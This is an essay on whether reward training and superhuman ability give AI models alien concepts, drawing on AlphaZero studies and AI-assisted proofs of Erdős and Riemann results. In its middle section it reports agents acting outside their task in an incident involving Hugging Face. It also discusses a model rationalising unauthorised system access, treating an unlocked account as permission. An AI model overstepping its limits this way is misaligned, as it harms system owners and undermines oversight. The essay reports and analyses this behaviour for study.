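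General methods don't necessarily replace special-purpose ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing Claude's features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so this route affected the answer. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Both routes lead to Austin, so we can't tell from the answer alone how much Claude depends on either.

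## What reward training and superhuman ability do to a model's concepts

Pretraining pushes a language model toward the concepts people use, even when others would work better, because it trains the model to predict text that people wrote. Reward training doesn't add this pressure, since it tends to keep changes to the weights that earn more reward, whether or not people use the resulting concepts.

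Suppose a model is trained to predict the next word in millions of doctors' notes. To do this, it needs the doctors' own categories, such as migraine and epilepsy, even if there are better ways to group the patients. Now suppose developers reward the model whenever a patient recovers. If some patients with each diagnosis respond to the same drug, the model could earn more reward by grouping those patients together than by using the two diagnoses, and it may come to rely on the new category. It would still need the old categories to talk to doctors.

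Human writing also becomes less useful for training as a system passes human ability. The training text contains correct sums, but not answers to problems that no person has solved. Beyond human ability, training depends more on whether an answer works than on whether it resembles what a person would have written.

### How reward can outweigh human habits

Developers often limit the effect of reward by penalising a model for moving away from what it would have written before. With the usual penalty, the ideal result of training follows a formula:

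P(method after training) ∝ P(method before training) × exp(success rate ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a heavier penalty. Suppose a model uses a familiar human method 99 per cent of the time and an unfamiliar method the rest of the time. The familiar method succeeds in 70 per cent of cases and the unfamiliar one in 90 per cent.

| β | Chance of the unfamiliar method after training |
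|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.02 | more than 99% |

The model keeps its human habit under a heavy penalty, even though the other method is better, but almost abandons the habit under a light one.

If the model had no chance of trying the unfamiliar method, reward could not make it more likely, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. In practice, a model can reach a new method through small variations on old ones, but it starts from what people have written. Researchers disagree about how much it can learn beyond that. Anthropic cites one study from 2025 in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

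A model can find a better method without forming new concepts. A chess player can improve by noticing forks more often, without learning anything that other players don't know. So reward training could make a model's behaviour superhuman while leaving most of its concepts unchanged.

### Whether aligned habits survive hard training

Pachocki does not assume that AI will follow human principles, because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours. That difference removes one reason to expect AI to resemble us, but pretraining on human writing gives us another. He also argues, more specifically, that what a model learns from pretraining may not last.

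He describes two ways developers make models behave well. One is to reward good behaviour directly, usually with an AI judge that compares the model's actions with written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned.

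The other way is to draw on the good behaviour in human writing, for example by having the model play a good character, as in the persona selection model. Pachocki thinks this may fail if developers then train the model hard on very difficult goals. A model that begins with well-meaning thoughts can learn to distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably included an example of this.

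A model that has learned never to enter a computer system without permission might start to treat an unlocked account as permission if it is then rewarded for finishing tasks that are nearly impossible without access. It would still agree with us about ordinary cases of permission but not about unusual ones, so it would no longer be human-like in the fourth sense.

But people do this too. An employee who badly wants a file may persuade himself that nobody would mind, and we don't conclude that he has an alien concept of permission. A model also needs some grasp of the human concept to make a convincing excuse. Pachocki's argument therefore gives us more reason to doubt that human values will survive hard training than that human concepts will.

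By contrast, the researchers at Anthropic had not noticed their persona account becoming less accurate as post-training grew in 2025, though they did not measure this. They think it could become less accurate if developers train models for work that no human character does. Their examples, all of which an AGI might do, are interpreting industrial sensors or genetic data and directly running equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

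On the other hand, each new model also learns from text about earlier AI systems. This text could gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant, and later models might keep playing that familiar character even as it became less and less like a person.

Neither company gives a figure for how much reward training it would take to change a model in this way. But Pachocki observes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. If reward changes a model's concepts, the change should appear early in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

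### Clearer at first, then stranger

Chris Olah once sketched a chart of how easily people can understand a model's concepts as the model becomes more capable. The line starts high because very simple models do so little that people can follow them. It drops for somewhat better models, which are too weak to form the right concepts and rely on confused ones instead. It rises again towards human level, where models have clear concepts like ours, then falls beyond it as their concepts become increasingly alien.

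A very simple program might pick out dogs by their average colour, and a better one by a mix of fur and grass. A program about as good as a person might use ears, muzzles and tails, while a much better one might use something we have no word for.

The chart is a conjecture, not based on measurements. The rise towards human level has some support, because better vision networks tend to resemble one another more, and the dimensions they share resemble the brain's. But a single line is probably too simple, since a system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. Chess, mathematics and friendship may each need their own line. Pachocki similarly notes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human skill.

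Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, uses Olah's chart and gives three reasons to expect strange concepts:

- Many sets of concepts may fit the world, and ours depend partly on human needs and human brains.
- Some concepts may be more useful than ours, especially for hard scientific questions.
- Reality may be very unlike our picture of it, so a system that models it better would move away from that picture.

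Inventing better concepts takes computation, and using them sometimes takes more. For example, nobody needs quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land. But an advanced concept can also save work by showing that a new problem is a case of one already solved. Del Rivo expects the extra computation to matter less as systems become more capable.

Del Rivo thinks that concepts of everyday things such as dogs, tables and round objects are unlikely to drift. This prediction applies only to a system that can already recognise dogs reliably. Making such a system more capable should not make its concept of a dog stranger, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. Similarly, our concept of a dog has changed much less since ancient Greece than our physics has.

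Evidence from vision networks weakens this argument. Ilyas and colleagues found useful cues that people can't see, so the features people use are not the only good ones. Even if an AGI kept our category of dogs, it might recognise dogs by cues we don't use.

Drift is much more likely in the concepts of physics and mathematics, since people themselves keep replacing these with better ones. Del Rivo also expects it in specialized concepts, which people invent for a particular activity. In chess, for example, any object can be a pawn if the players agree to move it by the rules for pawns, and nobody would have thought of the concept without the game. An AGI would probably invent many such concepts for activities that people have never thought about.

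Promises and permission are harder to classify. They depend on shared rules, as pawns in chess do, but an AGI that dealt with people would have to understand ours. It might also develop other concepts for dealing with copies of itself. For example, if two copies share all their memories, a promise between them may need different rules from a promise between strangers.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

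DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person without seeing a human game. It was given the rules and played against itself, and it was rewarded only for the results. If learning by reward always led to alien concepts, AlphaZero should have many of them.

Many of AlphaZero's concepts seem familiar. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could use probes to read a range of human chess concepts from its activations, including which side had the more valuable pieces. Probes alone can't show that AlphaZero divided up the game as people do, but the information did not come from human players, so the game itself must have made it worth tracking.

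Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players lack, in a study published in 2025. They began with positions in which AlphaZero considered several lines of play and judged one clearly better than another. They recorded its activations along the better line, z⁺, and along the worse one, z⁻. Then they searched for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

in many such pairs. The dot means multiplying and adding, as in the odd-one-out formula. A list that passes this test captures something that the better lines have more of, which could be an idea that guides AlphaZero's choice. The researchers preferred lists consisting mostly of zeros, because these pick out something more specific.

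They then filtered the candidates in two ways. To see whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version choose the stronger one's moves in other positions of the same kind. To see whether it was new, they compared AlphaZero's activations for its own games with those for human games, and kept concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the activations for its own games.

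Four grandmasters tested the remaining concepts. Each first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the result suggests that some ideas in a superhuman system can be new to experts yet learnable.

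The study doesn't show how common such ideas are. Its filter removed every concept that the weaker network could not learn from examples, so it would have removed any unteachable ones. A rejected concept might have been alien, or just noise in the search. The grandmasters' success is therefore evidence only that some superhuman knowledge is teachable.

### Old tools in unexpected places

Mathematics is a better test for an AGI that learns from people, because language models have learned from the mathematical literature and have begun to solve problems that none of its authors could solve. Del Rivo predicts new concepts in this field soon after a system passes human level.

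In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model exceeded this limit using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

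The model's idea surprised experts, but it consisted of concepts they already had. They were also able to use it elsewhere, which is stronger evidence that they understood it than being able to follow the proof line by line.

The October and November proofs concerned a much more famous problem. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about a function whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. If Riemann was right, errors like this never grow much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which is 1,000 for a million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis sets a weaker limit, which replaces the square root with a fixed power between 1/2 and 1.

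OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, with a 199-page explanation written by AI. The Hindustan Times reported that researchers who examined it found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that people had toyed with many of them but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which is the same claim about a wider family of functions. Keating's first impression was that this proof used "completely different ingredients", but no one had yet had time to work through it, because Alpöge had released it only as 17 million lines of computer code.

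According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof therefore doesn't show what Claude would have found without a person.

### A long proof and an unfamiliar one

The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The newspaper's article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel separately, so a mistake in one is unlikely to occur in the others. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof within a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians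 knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist observes that a proof once couldn't exist unless its author understood it, but that people can now have a proof without understanding it. People can fail to understand a proof because it is too long or because it uses concepts they don't have. Only unfamiliar concepts would be evidence that the model thinks in an alien way.

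Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand would fill many pages, but a child could follow every step. By contrast, "2 − 3 = −1" would baffle anyone who had never heard of negative numbers, even though it is very short. The 17 million lines could be hard to understand because of their length, because they use unfamiliar concepts, or both.

Most of their length turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real version at about 60,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also acknowledged that the code contained many unnecessary developments. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000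 lines, less than half of 1 per cent of the original. The short version proves exactly the same theorems.

Lean limits how alien a proof can be, because it accepts a new term only if the code defines it, directly or through other definitions, in Lean's basic language. Every concept in a Lean proof therefore has a definition. But a proof can still include a concept that nobody has a use for yet, so that mathematicians can check its definition without seeing its purpose. They would understand the concept properly once they could tell where else it applied.

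The code also contains only the finished argument. Claude may have found that argument by using distinctions that don't appear in it, just as it added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. To find out, researchers would have to study Claude's activations while it worked on the proof. If the proof used only familiar concepts, the result wouldn't depend on alien ones, but Claude could still have them.

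### What later readers have found

According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Readings of Claude's proof so far point more towards a new connection.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages. The first establishes a limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that a zero in the wrong place would break this limit, and the third uses a known symmetry to show that the remaining zeros lie on Riemann's line. According to the guide, the first stage comes from established tools, including theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The proof is unusual in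 how many of these it links together. It would use a chain of about a thousand to study the primes up to a million.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been translating the proof into the language of classical number theory. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on this work, describes one of its central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. In a simple case of such a conflict, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but lies between −500 and 500 must be zero. Claude's proof constructs far more complicated objects, but a mathematician would recognise this kind of reasoning.

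The neuroscientist Tony Zador measured how widely the Riemann proof draws on existing mathematics. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to an even division among 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. The comparison included three theorems that people had proved, among them Fermat's Last Theorem.

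Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a person could. On this view, Claude's advantage was its ability to search the tools of every field at once, and it did not need a new kind of mathematics. The unit-distance result also fits this view. But Zador sorted the steps automatically, by the names of files and results, and says he is not a mathematician. Any unnecessary steps in the code would also have affected the count.

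The translations may make the proof look more familiar than it is, because Rubinstein set out to explain it in classical terms, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Quine's warning that translators adapt alien patterns to their own applies here too. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, said soon after the announcement that it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. In December he noted that no human yet fully understood it.

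The translations are also incomplete at the most important point. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft guide that derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves an essential arithmetic bound unproved. According to the illustrated guide, the main difficulty of the proof is in the same kind of estimate.

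If Claude introduced a concept that mathematicians lacked, it is most likely in this part of the proof. A new definition there would not be enough to show this, since mathematicians make up definitions for a single proof all the time. The example would be more convincing if the definition also made other theorems easier to prove, as negative numbers did in arithmetic.
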